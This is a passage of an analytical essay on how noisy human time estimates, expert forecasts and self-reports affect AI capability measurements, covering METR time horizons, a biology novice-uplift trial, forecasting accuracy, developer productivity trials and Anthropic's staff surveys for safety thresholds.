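The last row uses the earlier formula for correlated errors. A correlation of 0.1 could easily arise if the same few researchers estimated most of the tasks, and it widens the 95% range from 23% to a factor of two. The table leaves out any constant error that the researchers share, which averaging would not remove.

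### What the noise does to 50% and 80% horizons

Independent errors in task-length estimates don't cancel in the time horizon as they do in a simple average. Some tasks are among the longest on METR's list because someone overestimated their length. If a model completes a six-hour task that METR lists as taking 18 hours, it counts as a success on an 18-hour task in the fit, which raises the 50% horizon of the strongest models. Underestimates put hard tasks among the easy ones. A model that fails a four-hour task listed at 20 minutes appears unreliable on short tasks, which flattens the fitted curve and lowers the 80% horizon.

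METR estimated the size of these effects in two ways. First, it replaced every length above eight hours with eight hours. Recent models' 50% horizons fell by 10–15%, while older models' horizons and 80% horizons changed less. Some models still had 50% horizons above eight hours, which METR takes to mean that a few wildly overestimated tasks were not responsible for the high values. However, those horizons were longer than any task in the capped data, so they came from extending the curve. The cap also can't correct overestimates below eight hours, such as a two-hour task estimated at six.

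The second approach, SIMEX (short for "simulate and extrapolate"), starts by making the data worse. METR multiplied the task lengths by random errors of the kind it had measured, refitted the horizon, and repeated this for 200 simulated datasets at each of several noise levels. It then fitted the relation

horizon with added noise/original horizon = *e*^(*bλ*)

where *λ* is the variance of the added noise as a multiple of the noise already present, and *b* comes from the simulations. Setting *λ* to −1 gives an estimate of the horizon without any noise.

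For Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest horizon at the time, this reduced the 50% horizon by 36%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 38 minutes, and raised the 80% horizon by 9%, to 1 hour 16 minutes. A 36% reduction implies that doubling the noise would raise the 50% horizon by about 56% on average, but the 95% range for that increase in the simulations was 0 to 150%. METR concludes that the correction for the strongest models' 50% horizons is probably around 30% but could be anywhere from 0 to 60%. For 80% horizons, it estimates an increase of about 20%, with 0 to 50% possible.

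METR also repeated the correction with other curves. Across four versions of the curve, the estimate of Opus 4.6's 50% horizon ranged from roughly 8 hours 20 minutes to 12 hours before the correction, and from 6 hours 49 minutes to 7 hours 51 minutes after it. All four corrections assume the same amount and form of noise, so their closer agreement is encouraging but weaker support than it looks.

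The choice of tasks probably affects measured time horizons more than errors in task length do. Excluding METR's public tasks cut Opus 4.6's 50% time horizon by 40%. The published confidence intervals often extend by a factor of two in each direction, and they account for the choice of tasks but not for errors in task length. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

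### What a shared bias would change

If every task length were too high by the same factor, every horizon would be too high by that factor, because the curve depends only on the ratio of task length to horizon, *t*/*h*. The growth in horizon from one model to another would not change. Independent errors in task length also have little effect on the long-run trend. When Kwa and colleagues multiplied all their task lengths by random factors drawn from the spread of the timed attempts, the date at which they expected models to reach a one-month horizon barely changed.

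A bias that affects only long tasks is more serious, because early models' horizons depend on short tasks and recent models' on long ones. In a post on the method's limitations, one of the original paper's main authors at METR credits this point to a colleague, Tom Cunningham. The post's author thinks the effect on the long-run trend would be small, because the longest tasks are roughly 10,000 times as long as the shortest, but accepts that METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025.

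An error in the estimated length of long tasks distorts the doubling time more when the trend covers a shorter period. Suppose horizons appear to rise from 10 minutes to 320 minutes over 20 months, which is five doublings at four months each. If the long tasks really take half as long as estimated, the final horizon is 160 minutes and the doubling time is five months. Over the last eight months alone, the same correction leaves one doubling instead of two, so the doubling time is eight months instead of four.

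Annotators sorted the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark drawn from real open-source software, by how long each would take an engineer who had spent a few hours getting to know the code. Kwa and colleagues had contractors attempt four problems estimated at less than 15 minutes, which took them 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Two problems estimated at one to four hours took between two and three hours, as expected.

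Six problems are very few, and the contractors didn't have the few hours of preparation that the annotators assumed. That difference could explain the whole pattern, since unfamiliarity with the code adds proportionally more time to a quick fix than to an afternoon's work. Whatever the cause, underestimating the time for easy problems makes the horizons of weak models too low and later progress look too fast. Using the annotators' times, the 50% horizon rose from 0.83 minutes for Claude 3 Opus to 51 minutes for OpenAI's o1, almost six doublings. On METR's own tasks it rose from 6.4 to 39 minutes, or 2.6 doublings. Some of the gap may come from differences between the tasks, but Kwa and colleagues consider the annotators' underestimates a likely contributor.

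### Inferring human times from model results

Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026) consider human timing too expensive and noisy to repeat for every new benchmark, so in *BRIDGE* they infer each task's difficulty from which models succeed on it. They then convert difficulty into human time using a line fitted to METR's tasks, which explains 81% of the variance in the logarithm of human time. The resulting time horizons double about every six months, close to METR's original figure of seven months.

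This method still needs good human times, because the conversion relies on METR's, some of which are estimates. It also doesn't work for tasks that no model has solved, and Liu and colleagues left these out of their cybersecurity test. The good fit is less impressive than it sounds because METR's tasks run from one second to 30 hours. A range that wide can produce a high correlation even if the line's estimates for individual tasks are off by several times the tasks' length.

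A change that makes a task slower for people can make it easier for a model, so the model's results alone can give the wrong idea of which version takes people longer. Kwa and colleagues modified a task of finding a fact in a folder of reports by scrambling the file names and removing the report's name from the instructions. The time people needed rose from 24 to 53 minutes, but o1's success rate also rose, from 34% to 50%, because it stopped searching for a name that didn't match the file.

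### Estimates by bankers, consultants and lawyers

In *APEX-Agents*, Vidgen, Mann and colleagues (2026) checked time estimates for work outside software. Their benchmark has 480 tasks from investment banking, management consulting and corporate law, and the professionals who wrote each task estimated how long it would take. Other professionals, who had neither written nor reviewed the tasks, then completed 96 of them from scratch. Those 96 tasks took 1.37 hours on average, compared with an average estimate of 1.70 hours.

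The paper reports an overestimate of "0.45 hours or 33%", but that figure compares the measured time for the sample with the average estimate for the whole benchmark, 1.82 hours. The estimate for the sample itself exceeds the measured time by 0.33 hours, or about 24%.

Even the 24% gap could arise without professionals tending to overestimate, because these appear to be ordinary averages, in which large overestimates count for more than large underestimates. If one person estimates four hours for a one-hour task and another estimates 15 minutes, both are off by a factor of four, but their average is just over two hours. Estimates vary more than timed attempts, so this effect raises their average more. With errors as large as those METR found, it would by itself put the average estimate about 28% above the average measured time, even if the typical estimate were right.

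The professionals' errors may well have been smaller than that, in which case some of the 24% would be real bias. Vidgen and colleagues report only averages, so nobody can calculate limits of agreement or the size of a typical error. They also don't split the measured times by profession, although the lawyers' estimates averaged 2.40 hours and the bankers' 1.36. The study supports using such estimates for the average length of a large set of tasks, but provides little evidence of their accuracy for any one task.

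### Cybersecurity tasks

Cybersecurity has no published comparison as detailed as METR's, although time horizons for hacking already inform government work. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* acknowledges that the estimates could be too high or too low but doesn't say how large the errors are likely to be. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and few people have completed them in timed attempts. If AISI had only estimates for these six, with errors like METR's, their average length would be uncertain by a factor of about 2.3.

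Stanford CRFM's *Cybench* (2024) uses 40 tasks from hacking competitions and measures each task's difficulty by how long the first team took to solve it, which ranged from 2 minutes to almost 25 hours. These times are real measurements, but only of the fastest team. If teams' times varied as much as those of METR's contractors, the fastest of 100 teams would typically finish in about a seventh of the usual time. Teams can also divide up the work, which a single expert can't do.

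Peters (2025), in *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity*, used these first-solve times as his main guide when estimating the length of other competition tasks, so their bias carried over into his estimates. He found a 50% horizon of only six minutes for the best models of mid-2025. When a reader objected that first-solve times were too short, he agreed that this could be a significant reason why his horizons were so far below METR's. In a later update, *Extending Cyber Task Horizons* (2025), he says that his estimates relied heavily on help from AI. He plans to pay a security professional for new ones and check them against first-solve times where these exist. That check would be useful, but if the new estimates closely matched the first-solve times, they would probably be too short for an ordinary expert.

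A newer study by the research firm Lyptus Research involved ten security professionals and found much longer horizons. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex succeeded half the time on tasks that would take experts about three hours. That is 30 times Peters's figure for models released roughly eight months earlier. At Lyptus's doubling time of 5.7 months, eight months of progress would account for less than a threefold increase, leaving a gap of about elevenfold. A sevenfold bias from first-solve times could explain most of that gap, but so could differences in the tasks or in how the researchers ran the models.

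## Forecasts of test and trial results against the outcomes

METR's estimates of task length were often wrong by large factors, but an average over many tasks could still be close. Forecasts of what AI will achieve have tended to err in the same direction on a given question, so averaging them does not correct the error. In biology, forecasters greatly overestimated how much language models would help beginners in the laboratory. Forecasters also expected models to match a top team of virologists on a written test over five years later than the models did.

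### The Active Site trial

Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, tested whether language models help beginners with the laboratory work involved in making a virus from its genetic sequence. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the randomised trial, which had 153 participants, most of them undergraduates. They had 39 four-hour laboratory sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Seventy-seven could use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 had only the internet. Neither group received protocols or any training in technique beyond safety, and both had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

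The main measure was how many participants completed all three core tasks, with unlimited attempts at each. They had to keep human cells alive through three rounds of regrowth, assemble two loops of DNA from supplied fragments, and produce a harmless virus in cultured cells. Staff who scored the samples did not know which group had submitted them. Four of the 77 participants with language models (5.2%) completed all three, as did five of the 76 without (6.6%).

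The effect of the models is very uncertain because there were so few successes. The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, but the 95% interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have more than doubled the success rate or cut it by three quarters. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40.4% with models and 18.8% without. At the rate they saw in the internet-only group, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

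The planning figures were also a kind of forecast, based on pilot simulations. The actual rates for DNA assembly and virus production in this table were calculated from the differences and ratios that Hong and colleagues report.

| Task | Internet only, planned | Internet only, actual | With models, planned | With models, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 53% | 55% | 58% | 69% |
| DNA assembly | 58.5% | 18% | 85.5% | 16% |
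| Virus production | 42% | 12% | 63% | 18% |
| All three | 18.8% | 6.6% | 40.4% | 5.2% |

Hong and colleagues say that novices did much better at cell culture than anyone expected, but their own planning figure for that task was almost exactly right. The large errors were in the other two tasks, which were much harder for novices than the pilot work and the experts they consulted had suggested.

The trial does contain some evidence that the models helped. Participants with models were ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked steps and succeeded at cell culture about six days earlier. Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks (the three core tasks plus pipetting and measuring RNA) and estimated that the success rate on a typical task was 1.42 times the rate without models, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight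 than the planned comparison. Still, the trial's results are about as consistent with a modest benefit as with no benefit.

The result is also limited to models from mid-2025. Participants did not get OpenAI's GPT-5 until August, when the trial was more than half over. Hong and colleagues warn against using their figures to estimate the worst that the most advanced models could do.

### What the forecasters expected

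The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results before they were available. Parry, Williams and colleagues give these median forecasts for the share of participants who would complete all three core tasks in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

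| Group | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Trial result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups.

A trial this small gives an imprecise reference value. The 95% interval for the internet-only group runs from about 3% to 15%, so either the superforecasters' 8% or the overall median of 12% could be beginners' true success rate. For participants with models, the interval is about 2% to 13%, which excludes every median in the table. Even if the true rate had been the superforecasters' 16%, only about one in 280 such trials would have produced four or fewer successes.

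The virologists look worst in the table largely because they overestimated beginners. Their two medians imply that models would raise the success rate by a third, whereas the superforecasters' medians imply a doubling. Hong and colleagues' pooled analysis estimates that models multiplied the success rate on the three core tasks by 1.32, which is very close to the virologists' figure. This is only suggestive, because the ratio of two medians can differ from the ratio that a typical virologist had in mind, and the pooled estimate is very uncertain. Still, an evaluator who already knew how often beginners succeed without models might have done better to ask the virologists, rather than the superforecasters, how much models help.

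Parry and colleagues caution that the differences between groups are noisy. If virologists and the other respondents held the same views, a gap at least as large as the one in their forecasts for participants with models would arise by chance about 6.5% of the time. The figure for superforecasters against all the experts is 24%. Because a few extreme answers can distort the averages these tests compare, Parry and colleagues also drew repeated random samples from the respondents and compared the medians. Superforecasters had the lowest median and virologists the highest in more than 75% of the samples. They call this order robust, which seems too strong if it changed in as many as a quarter of the samples.

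Accuracy also varied a lot within the groups. Parry and colleagues ranked all 77 respondents on 12 questions whose answers were known by then, using a score that rewards ranges for being narrow and right. The top 15 were ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts, so two thirds of the superforecasters missed the top fifth. None of the 17 virologists reached it, which would happen only about 1.5% of the time if group membership made no difference. This is stronger evidence that the virologists were less accurate than the comparison of averages provides, but the pattern was visible only after the scoring.

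### The virology test

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. Respondents predicted when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which poses troubleshooting problems from virology experiments. The median respondent expected this after 2030. The researchers then had virologists take the test and found that OpenAI's o3 model had already reached the top team's level by April 2025.

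Lack of expertise is unlikely to explain the five-year error. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 78% of the experts had doctorates, and 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. But models reached the mark within months of the survey, so the respondents were mostly wrong about what models could already nearly do. They also had to guess how well a top team of virologists would score, because the researchers measured that only afterwards. Some of the error may therefore have come from overrating the team.

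Another study supports the test result. Justen (2025), in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, ran 27 models on eight biology benchmarks, ten times each. On the text-only questions from the virology test, the best score rose more than fourfold between late 2022 and April 2025, and o3 scored twice as high as expert virologists.

Participants in the Active Site trial could also use o3, which performed far ahead of forecasts on the written test, but the models available in the trial helped beginners less than forecasters expected.

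### Forecasts of benchmark scores

One test and one trial are too few to show a pattern, but benchmark forecasts provide many more comparisons. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends forecasting tournaments on milestones six to 24 months away, because no one can yet score forecasts of AI that matches people at most work. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel, LEAP, that collects forecasts of this kind. The writer Benjamin Todd joined the panel in August 2025, and in October 2026 he compared the panel's forecasts and his own with what had happened. The table gives figures from his comparison, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026).

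| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, higher than most | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro (programming) | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026, well above the average | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
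| Share of work tasks done with AI help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

All five forecasts were too low. Todd finds that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, and that AI experts underestimated it less. Heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, since what they expected within six months took six to 18 months. Their forecasts were close even though they have an obvious interest in promising fast progress.

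Longer-range forecasts have done even worse. In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences estimated when AI would solve a famous open math problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Their median estimate was about 2054. Todd reports that AI appears to have solved one of these problems in September 2026, although confirming the proof could take years.

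These misses are correlated. Progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster pace would last. Todd says his forecasts were often halfway between the old trend and the new one, and anyone who did the same would have been too low on every benchmark. The five rows in the table are therefore closer to one miss than to five.

Todd also blames a mistake about scale. On a benchmark where scores grow by a constant factor, a rise from 10% to 20% takes about as long as the earlier rise from 2% to 4%. If a score of 2% doubles every six months, it reaches 32% after two years, but a forecaster who saw the first doubling and added two points for each further half-year would predict 10%. This mistake is easy to avoid once someone has pointed it out, and Todd says his forecasts improved after he corrected it in late 2025.

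His account is limited as evidence because he is scoring his own forecasts as well as others', and people who write about a surprise tend to choose the examples that show it best. But he also reports that he and most others correctly forecast that AI would not have had large effects on national output or employment by now.

### What the OECD learned from expert ratings

Some forecasts may have been too slow because the forecasters did not know what existing models could do. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that advises mostly rich countries, had this problem when it asked experts to assess AI. Baret, Révai and colleagues describe studies from 2016 to 2022 in which computer scientists judged whether AI could answer questions from the OECD's survey of adult skills and from PISA, its test of 15-year-olds.

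The first study asked about a system that a team could build within a year for a million dollars. The system was hypothetical, so no test could show whether a rating was right. The experts also imagined different systems, with some picturing one that could answer only the questions they were shown and others picturing one with the broad ability those questions represent.

The OECD rewrote the instructions several times, but the ratings never reached an overall consensus, and kappa was generally low. Agreement rose on literacy questions but not on numeracy questions. When the experts discussed the numeracy questions, they found that they agreed about what AI could do, so much of the disagreement in their ratings came from how they had understood the task. Recruiting more experts was also difficult. The project identified 170 experienced computer scientists for the PISA science questions, but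 only 18 completed the survey, along with 15 graduate students.

Experts tended to base their ratings on whichever benchmark results they knew, and no one could keep up with the thousands available. The OECD therefore began to use the results directly, and asked experts to help select and interpret them rather than give ratings. Biologists were probably even less able than computer scientists to keep track of current results, which may be why so many of them placed the virology milestone after 2030.

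### Why the errors went in opposite directions

Outdated knowledge would explain why forecasts of test scores were too low, but it should also have made forecasts of the trial results too low. The most common explanation for the difference is that written tests and laboratory work require different things from a model. Hong and colleagues point out that experts write the test questions in technical language, whereas a beginner may not know what to ask or may fail to notice a wrong answer.

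Several observations from the trial support this. Models often gave wrong DNA sequences and materials for the assembly task. Participants who used models made their first requests for materials sooner, but did not request the correct ones any sooner. Forty percent of participants with models never uploaded an image, although a picture of struggling cells would be an obvious thing to show a model. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Between weeks 2 and 8, confidence in the models fell among participants who had them and rose among those who did not. Most of the forecasters were in a similar position to the participants without models, since they had not watched a beginner try to use a model at the bench.

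Poor manual skill is a less convincing explanation. More than half of the participants managed cell culture, which depends heavily on skills that people usually learn by watching someone else, and the models' clearest failure was in choosing DNA fragments, which is done on a screen. The important difference may be that in a test the model gets a complete question and is scored on one answer, while in the trial someone who could not tell a good answer from a bad one had to get a long series of steps right.

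One-sided errors were likely in both cases, even if people think about tests and laboratories in the same way, because forecasts had much more room to be wrong in one direction than the other. With a true success rate near 5%, a forecast could be at most about 5 percentage points too low but 95 too high. On the virology test, models were within months of reaching the mark when the survey took place, so a forecast could be only slightly too early but decades too late. This asymmetry does not explain why the virologists' errors were so much larger than the superforecasters'.

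One possible explanation is that specialists forget how hard their work is for a beginner, which would fit the virologists' forecast of 30% for people with only the internet. Another is that superforecasters tend to predict little change whatever the subject. Their forecasts would then be accurate for a trial where little happened and too low for benchmarks that rose quickly, which is what Parry and colleagues and Todd report. If that is the reason, their success in the trial is weak evidence of how well they would forecast a future trial where models help a lot.

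People also tend to overestimate the effect of whatever a trial is testing. Hong and colleagues cite a large study of social science forecasts that found this on average. This tendency is a plausible cause here, because researchers who spend eight weeks testing something usually expect it to have an effect.

The correct forecasts about output and employment fit the idea that people misjudge test results more than real-world effects, but the revenue forecasts do not, since revenue depends on real customers and still grew faster than superforecasters expected. Telling these explanations apart would require a survey in which the same people forecast how beginners using a model would do both on a written test and in the laboratory.

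### How respondents used the trial result

Parry and colleagues also asked about the risk that the trial was meant to help assess. Before learning the results, respondents estimated the probability that a human-caused outbreak in 2028 would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. The median was 0.3%, and the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. Three months later, 65 of the 77 respondents learned the trial results, saw each other's forecasts and answered again. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell to 0.2%, and the range narrowed noticeably.

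A small change is reasonable, because the trial measured only one of the many steps between a language model and an outbreak. Respondents still treated this kind of trial as relevant, and gave a median risk of 0.7% when asked to imagine a later one in which 25% of participants succeeded with models and 5% without.

Their starting point is harder to reconcile with the earlier survey, in which the median expert put the yearly risk at 0.3% and said it would rise to 1.5% if AI matched the top team on the virology test. AI had done so by April 2025, yet respondents in the later trial survey also started from 0.3%. They were partly different people answering a slightly different question, and some may not have heard about the test result. Others may have decided, once models had passed the test, that passing it meant less than experts had supposed. If so, evaluators should be careful with experts'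 statements about how much a future test result would change their minds.

The narrower range is no evidence that the new estimates are more accurate. Agreement can't reveal an error that everyone shares, as when the three security specialists all left out the same eight hours. Seeing each other's forecasts also makes shared errors more likely, since people move towards the group whether or not it is right. Suppose this raised the correlation between the errors of 65 forecasters from 0.1 to 0.5. Their answers would move closer together, but their combined forecast would be worth that of about two independent forecasters instead of about nine. Learning the trial result may also have improved the estimates, but the narrower range doesn't show whether it did. A year without such an outbreak wouldn't show which estimate was better either.

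A repeat of the trial would be a better check. After learning the results, respondents predicted that if Active Site ran the same trial in 2026 with newer models, a median of 7% of participants with models would succeed. The middle half of the answers ran from 6% to 7.5%, a difference of about one person in a group of 77. Chance would typically move the result by about two people, even if the true rate were known. Each respondent may have been less certain than this narrow range suggests, but as a group they stayed very close to a single result based on four successes. They also expected slow improvement, with a median forecast of 11% by 2030. Parry and colleagues wonder whether newer models will outpace these forecasts, as models have outpaced most forecasts of benchmark scores.

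## Self-reported speed-up against measured speed-up

In a 2025 METR study, experienced programmers believed that AI was saving them time when it was slowing them down. Yet programmers who work with AI every day should be better placed to judge how much it helps them than the people who forecast the biology trial, most of whom had never watched a beginner use a model at the bench.

Self-reported speed-up matters for safety because AI that speeds up AI research could produce dangerous abilities before anyone has prepared for them. Some developers therefore set safety thresholds for this speed-up. One of Anthropic's thresholds is AI doubling the overall pace of the company's AI progress. Anthropic's staff now use AI for almost all their research, so the company can't observe how fast it would progress without AI and relies partly on what staff report.

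### METR's 2025 trial

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 tasks that they wanted to do anyway, such as bug fixes and new features. A simulated coin flip determined whether they could use AI for each task. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

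METR expresses the effect as a change in time:

*S* = (average time with AI allowed/average time without AI) − 1

A negative value means that AI saved time. At −50%, tasks take half as long, so people work twice as fast. At +100%, tasks take twice as long.

| Source | Change in time | Equivalent speed |
|---|---|---|
| 34 economists, forecast | −39% | 1.64 times |
| 54 machine learning experts, forecast | −38% | 1.61 times |
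| The developers, forecast | −24% | 1.32 times |
| The developers, estimate afterwards | −20% | 1.25 times |
| Measured | +19% (95% interval +2% to +39%) | 0.84 times |

Before the coin flip, the developers estimated how long each task would take with and without AI. Their estimates averaged about 85 minutes with AI and 112 without. The economists and machine learning experts read a detailed description of the trial and predicted its result. They were paid for accuracy, up to $50 or $100.

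The developers' later estimate came from one question in an exit survey. They entered 2 if AI had made them twice as fast and 0.5 if it had made them half as fast, and Becker and colleagues gave more weight to those who had completed more tasks. The estimate depends on whether speeds or times are averaged. If one developer reports working twice as fast and another half as fast, their average speed is 25% higher than without AI, but their average time is also 25% longer. The choice of average would explain little of the 39-point gap between estimate and measurement unless the developers' answers varied very widely.

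The measured times were also self-reported, since the developers logged how long they worked on each task themselves. But logging time is much easier than estimating how long the same task would have taken without AI. Screen recordings also support the logs. On the tasks with usable recordings, the slowdown was 25% when measured from the recordings and 24% when measured from the logs.

To estimate the effect, Becker and colleagues fitted

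log *T* = α + β*A* + δ log *F* + error

where *T* is the time taken, *A* is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise, and *F* is the developer's forecast of the time without AI. The change in time is then *e*^β − 1. Including *F* corrects for differences in difficulty, since the tasks with AI happened to be slightly harder. The raw averages would have shown a 34% slowdown. The developers' judgement therefore made the measurement more accurate, even though they were wrong about AI. Their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times.

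The evidence that the 16 developers overestimated how much AI helped them is stronger than the evidence that it slowed them down. The confidence interval for the slowdown only just excludes zero, and a method that treats the developers as a random sample gives a somewhat wider interval. The developers estimated that AI cut their time by 20%, which is far outside both intervals.

The trial can't show how wrong each developer was about their own speed-up. If each developer did an equal share of the tasks, one person's measured effect would be uncertain by a factor of about 1.9 in either direction, which is larger than the average error the trial found.

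The developers knew which tasks AI would help with most. AI did not slow them down on tasks where they had expected it to save at least a third of their time, and it slowed them down more on tasks where they had expected smaller savings. They were like the hypothetical expert whose scores were always 30 points too high but ranked the systems correctly.

The developers were still wrong afterwards, which is surprising because they had done many tasks with and without AI and logged the times. Most people who answer such questions have much less evidence. The developers were wrong perhaps because AI made the work feel easier, although they disagreed about whether it did. In the recordings, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up when they had AI, and a larger share prompting, waiting, checking the output and doing nothing visible. They may have noticed the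 typing they avoided more easily than the time they lost.

The slowdown is a dated result that applies to the AI tools of early 2025 and to people who knew large, mature projects very well. Becker and colleagues caution that AI may save time on unfamiliar code.

### Why the follow-up is harder to interpret

METR (2026) published a follow-up in February with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who together worked on more than 800 tasks. The returning developers' tasks took 18% less time with AI (95% interval −38% to +9%), and the new developers' took 4% less (−15% to +9%). Both intervals include zero. METR thinks the true speed-up is probably larger, but considers the results only very weak evidence of its size.

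The main reason is that developers increasingly refuse to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One reported avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. If such tasks made up a tenth of the new developers' work, measured by time without AI, the true saving would be about 13% instead of 4%. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to give up AI.

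Time has also become harder to record, because developers often work on something else while an agent (an AI system that carries out a task on its own) is running. Someone who supervises three agents for an hour could log either an hour or 20 minutes for each task. Some developers also left tasks unfinished when the coin flip did not allow AI, and one completed none of their no-AI tasks.

METR's view that the trial missed large savings depends partly on the developers' expectations, which were badly wrong in 2025. But for the argument to hold, the developers only have to be right about which tasks benefit most from AI, and the first trial suggests that they can judge this. That trial gives much less reason to trust their estimates of how many hours they would have saved.

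METR is considering shorter experiments with better pay, and randomly assigning developers, rather than individual tasks, to work with or without AI. Neither change solves the problem completely. With the second, a developer who won't give up AI for one task is unlikely to agree to a month without it.

### METR's survey of technical workers

Surveys avoid this problem because nobody has to stop using AI. Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers how much AI helped them, and published the results in May. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. On three questions about the value of their work, the median estimates ranged from 1.4 to 2 times the value without AI.

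Speed and value can differ because AI changes what people choose to do. In METR's example, someone spends a tenth of the week building a website that would have taken 30 times as long without AI. If AI makes no difference to the rest of the week, the speed-up is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9. But without AI the person might never have built the site, and it may be worth very little. METR therefore considers value the better measure for AI research, even though respondents find it harder to estimate.

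METR doubts that the survey answers are accurate. Only about 2% of the people it emailed replied, and they may have had unusual views about AI. It also examined seven respondents who had reported a gain in value of ten times or more on at least two questions. In the two cases where it could see public results of the work, METR was confident that the respondents had overstated the gain. It was suspicious of two more and couldn't judge another two. In the seventh case, AI did seem to be doing a lot of productive work, but METR thought this increased speed or quantity more than value.

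METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group. METR thinks it slightly more likely that they corrected their answers because they knew about the 2025 trial than that they corrected too far or do work that AI helps with less. If people adjust their answers after reading about the error in self-reports, the size of that error will change over time, and subtracting a fixed amount won't remove it.

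Respondents also estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025. METR notes that this is close to the speed-up developers in its first trial forecast at about that time. But those developers' measured speed with AI was 0.84 times their speed without it, so the match doesn't make either estimate more credible. The 1.3 estimate could still be right for the survey's respondents, who did more varied work.

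METR knows of only one study, its own first trial, that measured the same quantity in the same people by both self-report and experiment. All estimates of how much people overstate their speed-up therefore depend heavily on data from 16 developers using AI tools from early 2025.

### Anthropic's staff surveys

In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that measuring the speed-up requires evidence from inside AI companies. Anthropic's main evidence for Claude Opus 4.6 was a survey of 16 employees. One question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. Anthropic concluded that the model could not.

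METR examined the survey in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. The survey's lowest answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so fifteen people who put the chance at 45% would have given the same answers as fifteen who put it at 1%, although estimates of 45% would be a reason for alarm. METR suggests adding an option for chances below 1% or letting people enter any percentage.

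Five of the 16 initially chose a higher answer. Anthropic contacted these five and concluded that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Four then put the chance below 50%, and the fifth never answered the question directly. Nobody asked the other 11 whether they had misunderstood the threshold, so the follow-up could correct only errors that had made answers too high. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, but it received only summaries of the conversations.

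The wording may also have influenced the answers. Staff were told at the start of the survey that it was a main input to the threshold decision, and the crucial question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see".

METR still agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low. It thought the staff survey had led to the right conclusion but could not have justified it alone. METR relied mainly on other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated a risky field of research. Anthropic had the right to veto the review but made no redactions.

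Anthropic polled 130 people for its next major model, Claude Mythos Preview. The larger sample would not remove errors that colleagues share because they use the same tools and hear the same opinions at work.

### From code output to the pace of research

Anthropic also has a measurement of output. In the second quarter of 2026, its contributors each merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. METR's Thomas Kwa used this to estimate how much more research each person produces, in an analysis with which some of his colleagues disagree. His simplest model is

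*U* = *M*^β

where *M* is the increase in code, β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI, and *U* is the increase in their total output. With *M* at 8 and β at 0.5, *U* is 2.83. Kwa chose 0.5 because it was roughly the median answer of people he had asked, so the result still depends on judgement. If β were 0.3, *U* would be 1.9, and if it were 0.7, *U* would be 4.3.

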